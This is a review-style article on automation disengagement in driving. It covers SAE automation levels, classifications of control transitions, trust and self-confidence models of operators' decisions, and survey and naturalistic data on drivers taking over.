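# Frameworks for automation disengagement: how models assign roles to the automated system and the human operator

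## What it means for automation to disengage

An automation disengagement occurs when an automated system stops controlling a task, either because the human operator switches it off or because it switches itself off. For example, a driver may cancel a car's automatic steering by tapping the brake, or the system may shut down after a camera fault without any input from the driver. Aircraft autopilots disengage too, as do systems that control a car's speed. Most of the evidence comes from cars because regulators have counted their disengagements and researchers have studied them for years.

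Disengagement differs from disuse, the human-factors term for leaving automation idle when it could be working. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) distinguishes the two by duration, treating a disengagement as a deactivation and disuse as something that can last. A commuter who switches the system off four times in one day, and back on each time, has produced four disengagements and no disuse. If another driver tries the system once, switches it off because she dislikes it and never uses it again, there is only one disengagement but prolonged disuse. A frightening disengagement may lead a driver to stop using the system permanently, but the number of disengagements is a poor guide to the amount of disuse.

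### Control, takeover and override

A transition of control is any change in whether the human operator or the automated system performs a control task. Disengagement is one kind of transition, and switching the system on is another, in the opposite direction. Transitions can also be partial. In some cars, a firm pull on the wheel ends the automatic steering while the cruise control keeps holding the speed.

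SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the most widely used classification of driving automation, discourages loose use of the word "control" because it has different technical, legal and everyday meanings. Saying that the driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car. A transition of control transfers the work of driving, but authority and legal responsibility may stay where they were.

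The dynamic driving task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time. BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a British vocabulary for the field, separates driving functions by time scale. Steering corrections within a lane happen over milliseconds and overtaking over seconds, while trip planning takes longer and so lies beyond the task. A system can do part of the task very well and leave the rest to the driver. For example, a car may hold its lane perfectly for an hour while the driver does all the watching of the road.

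A takeover is the human's resumption of control, but researchers have used the word in several ways. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers and found "takeover" used for the driver's part in a transition, for the whole transition, and as a synonym for "handover". They propose treating takeover and handover as parallel processes, in which one party picks up the task while the other gives it up. FAME's *Takeover* (2025), part of a European taxonomy of automated mobility, lists the two words as synonyms and applies them to transfers in either direction between human and machine. The narrower, human sense is more useful for studying disengagements because it allows for a disengagement without a takeover, as when a driverless car pulls over, stops and switches off with nobody at the wheel.

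The terms for measurements are also confused. Maggi and colleagues show that an influential 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues used "takeover time" for the warning period between the alert and the critical event, whereas a later international standard uses it for the driver's reaction time. A "takeover time of seven seconds" could therefore mean either how much warning the driver had or how long the driver took to react.

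An override is a human input, such as steering force or braking, strong enough to replace the automation's command. It doesn't always end the automation. With many cruise-control systems, a driver who presses the accelerator to pass a lorry overrides the set speed, and the system resumes that speed when the driver releases the pedal. Where an override does end the automation, engineers have chosen in advance the threshold of force above which the system switches off.

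An intervention threshold is a crude way to mark when the driver takes over. FAME's *Takeover time* (2025) ends its measurement at a "significant intentional intervention" by the driver, usually through the pedals, the steering wheel or a switch. A sensor can establish fairly easily whether a force was significant, but it is much harder to tell from the steering input whether the driver intended it. The threshold also registers the intervention late. Most of the studies that Maggi and colleagues reviewed detect it from steering or braking above a fixed level, but by then the driver has already looked up and begun preparing to act.

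The initiator of a disengagement is the party whose action or decision starts the transition of control. The trigger is the event or condition the initiator responds to. If a driver brakes because a cyclist appears, and the braking switches the system off, the driver is the initiator and the cyclist's appearance is the trigger.

### Who drives, who watches and who must act

When automation disengages, the human's task depends on how the human and the system had divided the driving. SAE International sorts these divisions into six levels. Level 0 has no sustained automation, and a Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed.

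Supervised driving automation, or Level 2, handles both steering and speed, while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiation of international vehicle rules, places "driver control assistance systems" at this level. These systems do part of the driving and require a driver to do the rest and supervise (UNECE, 2024). The system's part can be large. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), an article from the European road-safety group ETSC, a UN working party endorsed rules in January 2026 that let such systems begin overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, though the driver must still supervise the manoeuvre.

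From Level 3 upwards, the technology counts as an automated driving system because it performs the whole dynamic driving task. At Levels 3 and 4 it does so only within an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. The domain might be restricted to motorways, speeds below some limit, dry weather or clear lane markings. Level 2 systems also have such a domain, but SAE International expects only Level 3 and 4 features to monitor and enforce their own limits. A Level 2 car may therefore keep steering in conditions it was not designed for, and the driver is responsible for noticing this.

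When the automation cannot continue, somebody has to resume driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The hard shoulder is the obvious place to stop, but a car may have to stop in its own lane. The levels assign that duty as follows.

| While the system is on | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
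|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed | System | System | System |
| Who watches the road | Driver | System | System |
| Who acts when the system cannot continue | Driver, immediately | Human user, after a request or an obvious failure | System |
| What follows if the human asks to switch it off | It disengages immediately | It disengages immediately | It may delay |

Level 5 assigns the same roles as Level 4 but has no restricted domain. A Level 4 system may keep driving for a time after a passenger asks to take over (bottom row). It should disengage only once the car has reached a minimal risk condition or a driver is performing the driving task.

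Takeover requests are mainly a feature of Level 3 automation. FAME's *Takeover request (ToR)* (2025) defines one as a notification from the vehicle that the human driver will imminently have to perform some or all of the driving. SAE calls it a "request to intervene", and UN rules call it a "transition demand". SAE International describes two failures that show the difference a request makes. When a camera fails in a Level 1 steering feature, the feature displays a malfunction message and disengages at the same instant, so the driver has to steer at once. When a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 system, the system issues a request, slows the car and keeps driving for several seconds while the user gets ready. The Level 3 user needs this time because they may have been reading, whereas the Level 1 driver should, in principle, have been watching the road all along.

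An automation level describes the roles that the manufacturer intended, which may not match what people do. For example, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still has the duty to respond to a takeover request, and the system does not become Level 4.

### Car owners, test drivers and what counts

The word "disengagement" is used for both car owners and test drivers, whose situations are quite different. A car owner on a commute uses a supervised system for convenience and may switch it off for any reason, including to enjoy driving on a good road. A test driver is a trained employee who supervises an automated driving system during road tests. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes that job as monitoring the surroundings, the vehicle's responses and the automated system, and being able to take over the driving immediately.

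SAE International assigns levels by the intended design of the finished product, and treats calling a Level 4 prototype Level 2 just because a test driver is watching it as a mistake, even though the two look much alike from the driver's seat. A test driver's disengagement therefore bears on whether the system is ready to work without a test driver, while an owner's may show only that the owner did not want the system on at that moment. Employers' instructions also affect how often test drivers disengage the system, so a company that tells its staff to step in early will record more disengagements than a less cautious competitor with identical software.

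Definitions of disengagement also differ in which events they count. California's former rule, as the California DMV describes it, covered any deactivation, including precautionary ones. Its 2026 replacement covers only takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. If a test car has 20 deactivations in a week, 18 of them precautionary and two after a sensor fault, it has 20 reportable events under the former rule and two under the replacement.

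### An illustration: the car in the roadworks

Suppose a driver and a passenger are in a car whose supervised driving automation is steering and controlling the speed. The car enters roadworks where the lane markings fade, and it drifts slightly toward the cones. The passenger gasps, and the driver grips the wheel. The steering force crosses the override threshold, the system switches off 0.4 seconds later, and the log records "driver takeover".

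The events in the story are ordinary. Tesla users told Nordhoff that missing lane markings, construction, uneasy passengers and accidental force on the steering wheel were among the reasons for disengagements.

The log records that the driver ended the automation, which is defensible because the driver's hands supplied the force, and without it the system would probably have stayed on, at least for another moment. But the driver may have meant only to steady the wheel, and a startled grip can exceed the force threshold just as a deliberate takeover can. The system then shut off automatically, under a rule that an engineer had written long before the drive. The passenger also played a part. Had she been asleep, the driver might have waited, and the car might have detected the markings again or hit a cone. The timing is also less clear than the log entry suggests. The driver was pushing against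 the system for 0.4 seconds while it was still on, and at 60 km/h a car covers nearly seven metres in that time.

Why it ended is also unclear. The faded markings appear to have triggered the drift, but the driver may have been responding to the drift, the gasp or both. It is not clear that anything malfunctioned, either. SAE International does not call a temporary lapse in a Level 2 feature a "system failure" if the lapse comes from the inherent limits of the feature's design and the feature can otherwise keep doing its part. If the drift was such a lapse, this event would belong in a count of all deactivations but not in a count of failures.

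A Level 3 car might have left a different record on the same road. In one of SAE's examples, a motorway system that requires visible lane lines uses other means, such as a digital map or the vehicle ahead, to get through a short stretch without them. It issues a takeover request only when the lines stay obscured for longer. The log would then include a request, and perhaps no sign of the driver grabbing the wheel in surprise.

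Researchers have approached events like this one in five main ways. One approach classifies the disengagement by who started it and who is left in control, so the classification depends heavily on whether the driver's grip counts as starting it. Another treats it as the operator's decision and explains it by what the driver saw, expected and trusted as the cones came closer. A third treats the disengagement as a sign of a fault, either in the lane detection or in the wider system of design, testing and supervision that put the car on that road in that state. A more recent account models the driver and the automation as two agents that judge each other, and either can end the arrangement when the other seems unfit to continue. Advocates of shared control blame the all-or-nothing switch, since a firmer grip could have given the driver a larger share of the steering instead of all of it at once.

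## The view that a disengagement is defined by who starts it and who is left in control

One way to classify a disengagement is by who started it and who was driving afterward. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) built a full classification of transitions of control on this idea in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*. They wanted a common description that would fit any takeover experiment, because results depended so heavily on the particular automation, traffic and instructions that it was hard to generalize about drivers.

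### What the driver and the automation are doing

Lu and colleagues reduce driving to three tasks: steering, speed control and monitoring the road. They draw the car as a diagram with two pairs of switches. One pair connects the driver or the automation to the steering, and the other connects the driver or the automation to the accelerator and brakes. In a "static" driving state, exactly one switch in each pair is on, which allows four settings. (Both switches in a pair can also be on, which is shared control.)

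Lu and colleagues treat monitoring differently. They assume that the automation always watches the road, since machines are better than people at repetitive watching, so only the driver's monitoring varies. A number called alpha represents it, ranging from 1 when the driver is actively watching and knows what is going on to 0 when the driver takes in nothing, as when asleep. They fix alpha at 1 whenever the driver steers or controls the speed, because it is irresponsible to control a car without watching. When the automation does both, alpha can take any value, so one setting of the switches covers three states.

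| State | Steering | Speed | Driver's monitoring (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | 1 |
| 2.1 | Driver | Automation | 1 |
| 2.2 | Automation | Driver | 1 |
| 3 | Automation | Automation | 1 |
| 4 | Automation | Automation | Between 0 and 1 |
| 5 | Automation | Automation | 0 |

These states describe what the driver and the automated system are doing, whereas the SAE levels describe what they are supposed to do. In the same car, a driver who watches the road throughout is in State 3, while one who keeps glancing at a phone is in State 4. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is in State 5. Lu and colleagues argue that the SAE levels cannot describe some of the events that matter most, such as a system failing to issue a required takeover request, or a driver receiving one and doing nothing.

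*A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) defined alpha as the monitoring required of the driver, so the states roughly matched the levels of automation. Lu and colleagues later redefined alpha as the driver's actual monitoring behaviour, which made the states more informative but harder to establish. When they reviewed earlier experiments, they often had to infer the state from the task that participants were doing. A task that required constant looking indicated State 5, and one that required occasional looking indicated State 4. They found the task descriptions in many papers ambiguous.

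### Six types of transition

*Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) places transitions on a single line from fully manual to fully automated control. Lu and colleagues separate changes in monitoring from changes in control. For example, a driver who looks up from a phone moves from State 4 to State 3 while the automation stays on. A transition of control reassigns the steering, the speed or both.

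One framework classifies transitions of control by who initiates them, who is in control afterwards, and whether they are optional or mandatory. A transition is optional if no requirement or decision rule calls for it and the driver prefers it. It is mandatory if a rule demands it or one party is unable to drive. The framework treats every automation-initiated transition as mandatory, on the grounds that software only follows its rules, which leaves six types.

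| Initiator | In control afterwards | Optional or mandatory | Example | Disengagement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | Driver turns off cruise control on a quiet motorway | Yes |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | Driver notices a failure that the system has not reported | Yes |
| Automation | Driver | Mandatory | System reaches its limits and issues a takeover request | Yes |
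| Driver | Automation | Optional | Driver turns on cruise control | No |
| Driver | Automation | Mandatory | Driver feels a heart attack coming on and hands over | No |
| Automation | Automation | Mandatory | Emergency braking starts when the driver fails to react | No |

All three disengagements in the table leave the driver in control. A driverless car that stops on the hard shoulder and switches itself off has also disengaged, but it does not fit in the table because nobody controls it afterwards, and Lu and colleagues do not count that as a driving state.

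A driver who presses the button to switch on the automation initiates the transition, even if the car suggested it. Some traffic-jam assistants switch off when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for a set time, between 10 and 30 seconds depending on the manufacturer. Lu and colleagues treat this as automation-initiated because the time limit is a rule in the software, even though the driver's behaviour triggered the switch-off.

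The initiator is harder to identify when an outside rule forces the change. Lu and de Winter classified joining a platoon, a convoy of automated vehicles, as an automation-initiated transition. A year later, Lu and colleagues used the same example to illustrate a mandatory transition initiated by the driver. Both readings are defensible, since the platoon's rules require the change whether the automation or the driver carries it out.

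The distinction between optional and mandatory disengagements is even less reliable. Lu and colleagues describe a mandatory driver-initiated disengagement as one in which the driver "diagnoses that the automation is unable to drive". Suppose a car brakes for a plastic bag, and the driver wrongly concludes that the sensors have failed and switches the system off. Judged by the driver's diagnosis, the disengagement is mandatory, but it was in fact optional because the automation could still drive. A recording of the drive would usually show who started the disengagement and who steered afterwards, but it would look the same whether the driver had a good reason, a bad one or none.

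### Earlier schemes and transitions that fail

In 2008, Martens and colleagues classified transitions by who has control, who should get it and who initiates the change. *CityMobil* (Toffetti, Wilschut and colleagues, 2009), which Martens co-wrote, adds "to what degree" to the first two questions, since control can pass between any two levels of automation. *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (Maggi, 2022) explains the scheme's notation, which used H for the human, A for the automation, an arrow for the direction and a small "i" for the initiator. This gives four types of transition. Hoeger and colleagues (2011) extended the notation to name the levels on each side of the arrow, so that a driver-initiated change from highly automated to assisted driving has its own label. They also added symbols for transitions that fail or that one party refuses.

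Lu and colleagues dropped much of this. They argued that a scheme need not name both parties, because control that passes to one must have come from the other. They left out failed transitions because they wanted to describe what happened rather than what somebody intended, and because a "failed" transition is hard to define formally. They added a distinction between optional and mandatory transitions because the earlier schemes did not record why a transition occurred.

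Naming both parties works well when all of the driving changes hands. But if a driver pulls the wheel and the cruise control stays on, "driver in control" is true of the steering and false of the speed, so an accurate description also has to give the states (here, from State 3 to State 2.1). Leaving out failed transitions is a more serious problem. If a driver ignores a takeover request until the car stops in its lane, no transition to the driver has occurred, yet a safety researcher would want to count the event.

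Maggi and colleagues allow for such cases by defining the "initiator" as the party that requests a transition and the "receiver" as the party that gets the request. The receiver may refuse. A driver can ignore a request, and a future system that monitors the driver might decline to hand over control to someone it judges unfit. This changes the meaning of "initiator", since for Lu and colleagues an initiator always succeeds. Maggi and colleagues also object that hardly anyone uses the earlier schemes. None of the papers they reviewed had adopted them, and most just wrote "takeover" or "handover". They therefore attach their definitions to words that researchers already use.

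### Whether the initiator matters for safety

Lu and colleagues call a transition active when the initiator ends up in control and passive when the other party does. They expect passive transitions to be riskier. A driver who starts a transition to take control is usually ready for it, whereas a driver who receives a takeover request did not choose the moment.

Simulator experiments by Maggi partly support this view. Drivers did a distracting task while the car drove itself, then went through non-emergency transitions that either they or the system had started. After transitions they had started themselves, drivers were more engaged in steering, and steering assistance did not help them and sometimes worked against them. After system-initiated transitions, their eyes wandered more, and strong assistance was most useful in the first five seconds. The initiator therefore made a difference even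 though all the drivers had been distracted. But in both cases drivers needed about ten seconds before they could cope with a lane change, so choosing the moment does not seem to have helped them understand the traffic any sooner.

A driver who has to discover a failure unaided also makes an "active" transition, but is hardly prepared for it. *Towards Highly Automated Driving* (Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues, 2010) reports a simulator test from HAVEit, a European research project, in which eight people drove a 50-minute motorway course manually and eight drove it with automation. The people using automation had no serious trouble taking over, especially when they knew the system's limits, but they reacted later than the manual drivers to sudden events that the system had not detected. The groups were small, and the takeovers themselves led to no critical situations, but the test suggests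 that some active transitions are among the harder ones. Who starts a transition is a poor guide to risk on its own. Lu and colleagues themselves regard optional transitions as less critical than mandatory ones, because in an optional transition both parties are usually able to drive.

The driver's attention may matter more than who starts the transition or who is left in control. In the experiments that Lu and colleagues reviewed, drivers generally performed better after a transition if they had been monitoring the road more closely or had expected the change. An attentive driver may also spot a problem before the system does and start a transition that the system would otherwise have started. Who starts the transition would then depend partly on the driver's attention, so a comparison of driver-initiated and automation-initiated transitions on real roads could partly be a comparison of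 attentive and inattentive drivers.

### A transition as an interruption in stages

Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues (2019), in *Interrupted by my car?*, start from the driver's other activity, such as answering e-mail, and treat driving as the interruption. They divide the process into ten stages:

1. An alert sounds, or the driver decides to look up.
2. The driver first breaks off from the e-mail.
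3. The driver takes in the road and the car.
4. The driver puts the e-mail aside.
5. The driver physically takes control or gives some input.
6. The driver drives.
7. The driver hands control back.
8. The driver stops attending to the driving.
9. The driver finds the place in the e-mail.
10. The driver resumes writing.

People may alternate between the two tasks during stages 2 to 5, and again during stages 7 to 10. The switches in Lu and colleagues' diagram change at stages 5 and 7. Lu and colleagues define a transition as a process, but their diagram does not show its sequence.

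Janssen and colleagues illustrate the difference with imagined scenarios, two of which involve roadworks. In one, the car gives 30 seconds' notice. The driver looks up, sees that the lanes merge more than a kilometre ahead, finishes the last two sentences of an e-mail and takes over in good time. In the other, the car gives ten seconds' notice, and the driver drops the tablet, misses the merge and nearly crashes. Lu and colleagues' classification places both in the same category, because the automation initiates the transition and the driver ends up in control. Lu and colleagues deliberately left out urgency because they saw no clear way to separate emergencies from other cases. Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017), in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, partly address this by separating scheduled handovers, which the system knows about in advance (such as a motorway exit), from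 imminent ones.

In a third scenario, the driver notices heavy rain, increases the car's following distance, and goes back to the e-mail. For Janssen and colleagues, this is a brief self-interruption that passes through most of the stages. For Lu and colleagues, the driver's monitoring changes when the driver looks up and again when they return to the e-mail, but there is no transition of control, because changing a setting does not switch anything off.

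The staged account also suggests why it might matter who starts a disengagement. Janssen and colleagues assume that people who interrupt themselves already have some awareness of the traffic and so may move through the stages faster. But they also cite an experiment by Strayer and colleagues in which drivers still reacted more slowly than normal up to 27 seconds after they had finished using an in-car device. A driver who has just taken over may therefore still be distracted and steering with alpha well below 1. None of the six states covers this case, although Lu and colleagues say that distracted manual driving could be added.

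### Classifying the car in the roadworks

In the earlier example, a car drifts toward the cones where the lane markings fade, the passenger gasps, the driver grips the wheel and the system switches off. The car started in State 3 if the driver had been watching the road throughout, or State 4 if not, and ended in State 1. The driver was in control afterwards, and since the driver's grip supplied the force, the natural reading is that the driver initiated the transition.

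The transition was mandatory if the driver had judged that the car could not cope. It was presumably optional if the driver was only startled, because Lu and colleagues mention transitions that a driver initiates "by accident" when discussing optional ones. That fits badly with their description of optional transitions as "will-based", since a startled grip is hardly deliberate.

The automation could also be called the initiator, because its software ended the steering when a force crossed a preset threshold, much as a traffic-jam assistant switches off after a preset time without hands on the wheel. Both rules are in the software and respond to what the driver's hands are doing. Perhaps the difference is that gripping the wheel is an act and leaving it alone is an omission, but Lu and colleagues give no criterion for deciding who initiated the disengagement.

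Lu and colleagues explain that their diagram has no unit that sets the switches, so it does not establish who initiates a transition or the criteria for switching. It also leaves out sensor failures and drivers' mistakes about which mode the car is in. The HAVEit prototype did have such a unit. According to Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues, it takes in the driver's actions, an estimate of whether the driver is drowsy or distracted, and information about the vehicle and its surroundings. It then determines the best available mode and triggers a transition if the car is in a different one. Lu and colleagues leave the design of such a "switching agent" to future research, and suggest that it should also take into account the driver's habits and experience. Their classification applies only to a completed change, so it does not cover the faded markings, the drift and the gasp in the roadworks,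 which all came before the change.

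## The view that a disengagement is the operator's decision

Researchers who treat a disengagement as a decision start with what the operator believed about the automation and their own skill while the system was still on. In the roadworks example, they would ask how much the driver trusted the car to keep away from the cones and whether the driver expected to do better by hand.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Humans and automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which defines "use" as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by its operator. Switching a system off therefore counts as use. "Misuse" is overreliance, such as failing to monitor the system, and "disuse" is underreliance. Designers and managers commit "abuse" when they automate a function without regard for the people who will work with it. When a system shuts itself down, that is not use, because the operator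 did not choose it.

Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which are common when designers ignore how rare the real danger is. Suppose a collision warning sounds wrongly in 1% of safe moments, and real danger arises in one moment out of 10,000. The driver will hear about 100 false warnings for each real one, even if the sensor detects every real danger. Switching the warning off is an understandable decision, though it also removes the real warnings. Parasuraman and Riley list trust, workload and risk as influences on such decisions, but they thought the decisions were hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ greatly.

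### Trust against self-confidence

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Many researchers use this definition. In this literature, self-confidence is the operator's belief that they can do the task manually.

Lee (1992) studied trust and self-confidence together in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation supervised by Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant, dividing the work between manual control and three automatic controllers. They rated their trust and self-confidence as they went, and Lee introduced faults. In the first of four experiments, a fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work. Lee fitted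 a time-series model that combined the two ratings with each person's individual bias, and it explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. The third experiment repeated this result with different faults, and in the fourth, operators checked the controllers they distrusted more often.

Lee and Moray's finding is usually stated as a rule that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and take manual control when the reverse holds. Their model also included individual bias and the operator's previous use of the automation, so its percentages do not show how well comparing trust with self-confidence would predict the operator's choice on its own.

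In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) tested the comparison on a larger group of 155 undergraduates, who matched package barcodes while dispatching trucks as they filled. An automatic alert, which was right about 86% of the time, could tell them when a truck was full. They tried the task with and without the alert, then chose whether to have it on for the next block. They did this once with an easy version of the task and once with a hard one. Participants who never chose the alert had far more self-confidence than trust, and the gap was much smaller among those who chose it both times.

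However, the averages do not fit a literal reading of the rule. Self-confidence averaged about 6.4 on a ten-point scale and trust about 5.4, yet more than half of the participants turned the alert on. People may judge a machine by a different standard than they judge themselves. If so, the size of the gap between the two ratings is informative, but not which one is higher. Patton also collected the ratings after the choice, to avoid prompting participants to think about trust, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

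Still, self-confidence seems to help explain dependence on automation beyond what trust alone explains. Patton averaged the results of earlier studies, mostly of automation that was always present, and found a correlation of only 0.13 between trust and dependence. Actual difficulty made little difference in the truck experiment, where people were about as likely to choose the alert in the easy version as in the hard one. In a later experiment with a ship-detection task, however, perceived workload did affect people's choices.

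### A model of repeated decisions

A driver decides many times in one trip whether to keep the automation on, and each decision affects what the driver sees next. Gao and Lee (2006) modeled such sequences in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. They started from decision field theory, a mathematical account of how a preference builds up during deliberation until it crosses a threshold and becomes a choice.

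In their version, the operator first forms a belief about how capable the automation is. If the operator can observe its performance, the belief B moves toward the true capability C at each step n:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

The number b₁ reflects how clearly the interface conveys the automation's performance. At b₁ = 1 the operator sees it perfectly, and at b₁ = 10 the belief closes only a tenth of the gap per step. Trust T then follows belief:

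T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + ε(n)

The weight s, between 0 and 1, sets how much new information counts relative to existing trust, and ε is random variation. Self-confidence follows the same equation, with the operator's belief about their own manual ability in place of B. The preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. An operator using the automation switches to manual control when this difference falls below −θ, and one in manual control switches back when it rises above +θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

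Suppose a driver starts with trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.7, the weight s is 0.3 and the threshold θ is 0.1. The lane markings fade, and the driver's belief in the car's capability drops to 0.3. If self-confidence stays the same and we ignore random variation, trust after one step is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. Trust minus self-confidence is now −0.05, and the driver leaves the system on. After another step, trust is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.545. The difference is now −0.155, which is past the threshold, so the driver takes over.

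Now suppose the markings return and the driver's belief jumps to 0.9, higher than trust was at the start.

| Step | Believed capability | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | In control after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.800 | 0.100 | Automation |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.650 | −0.050 | Automation |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.545 | −0.155 | Driver |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.652 | −0.048 | Driver |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.726 | 0.026 | Driver |
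| 5 | 0.9 | 0.778 | 0.078 | Driver |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.815 | 0.115 | Automation |

The driver took two steps to switch the automation off and four to switch it back on. Trust is almost the same at steps 1 and 3, but the automation is in control at step 1 and the driver at step 3. So a person's trust in a system at a given moment is not enough to predict whether they will be using it. If belief had recovered only to 0.8, trust would have risen slowly toward its starting value without crossing the upper threshold, and only random variation could have led the driver to switch the system on again.

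The example is generous to the automation, because it assumes that the driver can see the car's capability recover while driving manually. Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose performance is always visible from automation that people can judge only while using it. An air traffic controller can watch how well the radar is working even while ignoring its information, but nobody can see how well a photocopier sorts pages without using the sorter. Automatic steering is closer to the photocopier. In that case, once the operator has switched to manual control, belief merely drifts back toward its initial value:

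B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n − 1)]

If b₀ is 50, the value Gao and Lee chose, and the initial belief is 0.8, the driver's belief would rise from 0.3 to 0.31 in one step. The driver's self-confidence may also grow in the meantime, as it did markedly in the data Gao and Lee used when operators ran the plant by hand during automation faults. A driver whose self-confidence had risen to 0.8 would need trust above 0.9 before switching the system back on.

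### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared their model with an experiment that See published in 2002. Twenty-four people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurization plant in four-minute trials over three days. Each trial began under automatic control, which the participants could switch off at any time. Half of them heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, and the rest heard unrelated noise. Faults of increasing size affected either automatic or manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators used the automation across the four conditions.

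That is a good fit, but Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for ones that matched these data. They acknowledge that the model needs testing on other tasks. The results they report for alternative values also suggest that some parts of the model affect the fit much more than others. In one condition, the chosen settings accounted for 79% of the variance. Setting θ to zero, so that operators switched as soon as trust and self-confidence crossed, cut this to 6%, whereas making trust respond immediately to new information (s = 1) only reduced it to 77%.

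The gap between the two thresholds therefore mattered a great deal, and gradual change in trust hardly mattered, at least for predicting which mode people used. People in the experiment tended to spend a whole trial in either automatic or manual control, whereas simulated operators in a model without a gap constantly switch between modes. The support for gradual change in trust comes more from participants' ratings, which correlated at 0.90 with the model's trust values in the same condition.

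### What drivers say about their decisions

An online survey of people who used partial automation on real roads supports the idea that trust matters, with some complications. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers...*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 628 users. They recruited respondents at Tesla charging stations, in owners' clubs and online forums, and among Toyota's European staff. Four in five were men, and most had a university degree.

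| "I disengage when..." | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I do not trust it | 76% |
| Driving is fun | 68% |
| I notice that I am becoming bored | 26% |
| I notice that I am becoming sleepy | 22% |

Nordhoff and colleagues call lack of trust the main reason for driver-initiated disengagements. Their question does not quite establish that, because respondents said whether they disengage in a given situation but not how often the situation arises. A driver who disengages twice a year out of distrust and every Sunday for fun could agree that they disengage for both reasons, though nearly all of their disengagements would be for fun.

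Gao and Lee's model also does not easily explain why drivers disengage automation for fun. A driver may switch off a system they trust completely because the road ahead has good bends, with no change in the perceived capability of the system or the driver. The original decision field theory could account for this because it includes the payoffs of each option, and enjoyment is a payoff, but Gao and Lee replaced payoffs with capabilities.

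The answers on sleepiness are more worrying, and the model may help explain them. A driver who is nodding off has good reason to feel less confident about driving manually. If self-confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.5 while trust stays at 0.8, the preference for automation triples. In the survey, 62% of respondents disagreed that they disengage when sleepy, as one would expect if they reason this way, although Nordhoff and colleagues did not ask about self-confidence. This reasoning is sound if the system can drive without supervision, but supervised driving automation needs a driver who is alert enough to watch the road.

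Perceived risk had a less consistent role than trust. In the main statistical model, how safe people felt was not significantly associated with any of the reasons for disengaging. When Nordhoff and colleagues added driver characteristics and ratings of the car's performance, people who felt safer were less likely to disengage out of boredom or because the system was distracting. But this larger model met only one of the researchers' four standards of fit. People with higher trust used the automation more and were more likely to do other things while it was on.

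### What drivers do in the seconds around a disengagement

Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled 16,446 clips of disengagements on real roads, from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. The clips show what happens in the last second before a driver takes over, which surveys and plant simulations cannot show. They come from cars fitted with openpilot, driver-assistance software made by comma.ai. Openpilot was controlling the car in about a third of the clips, and in the rest it recorded while the manufacturer's own system drove. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after, with video of the road and data on speed, pedals, steering and the vehicle ahead.

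About 60% of the clips showed a driver turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. These disengagements were also decisions, but they had more to do with the route or the traffic signals than with a loss of trust. Wang and Zhou excluded them, along with unclear cases, and kept 6,206 events in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle. They also excluded lane shifts in work zones, so they might well have left out the car in the roadworks.

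In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels just over two metres. Pressing the brake usually switches the system off, so much of the lead is the time the software and sensors took to register the driver's input. Any decision to take over came before the driver began to act, so the lead does not measure how long drivers spent deciding.

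Drivers may also have initiated some of the other 34.4%, because the measure counts only the brake and the steering wheel. A driver who cancels with a button and then brakes has acted first but is not counted as having done so. Wang and Zhou caution that the timing does not identify the cause of every disengagement. In a smaller sample of 308 disengagements that they examined more closely, 209 began with the brake and only 12 had no recorded driver input.

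Taking over did not immediately make the situation safer. In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement.

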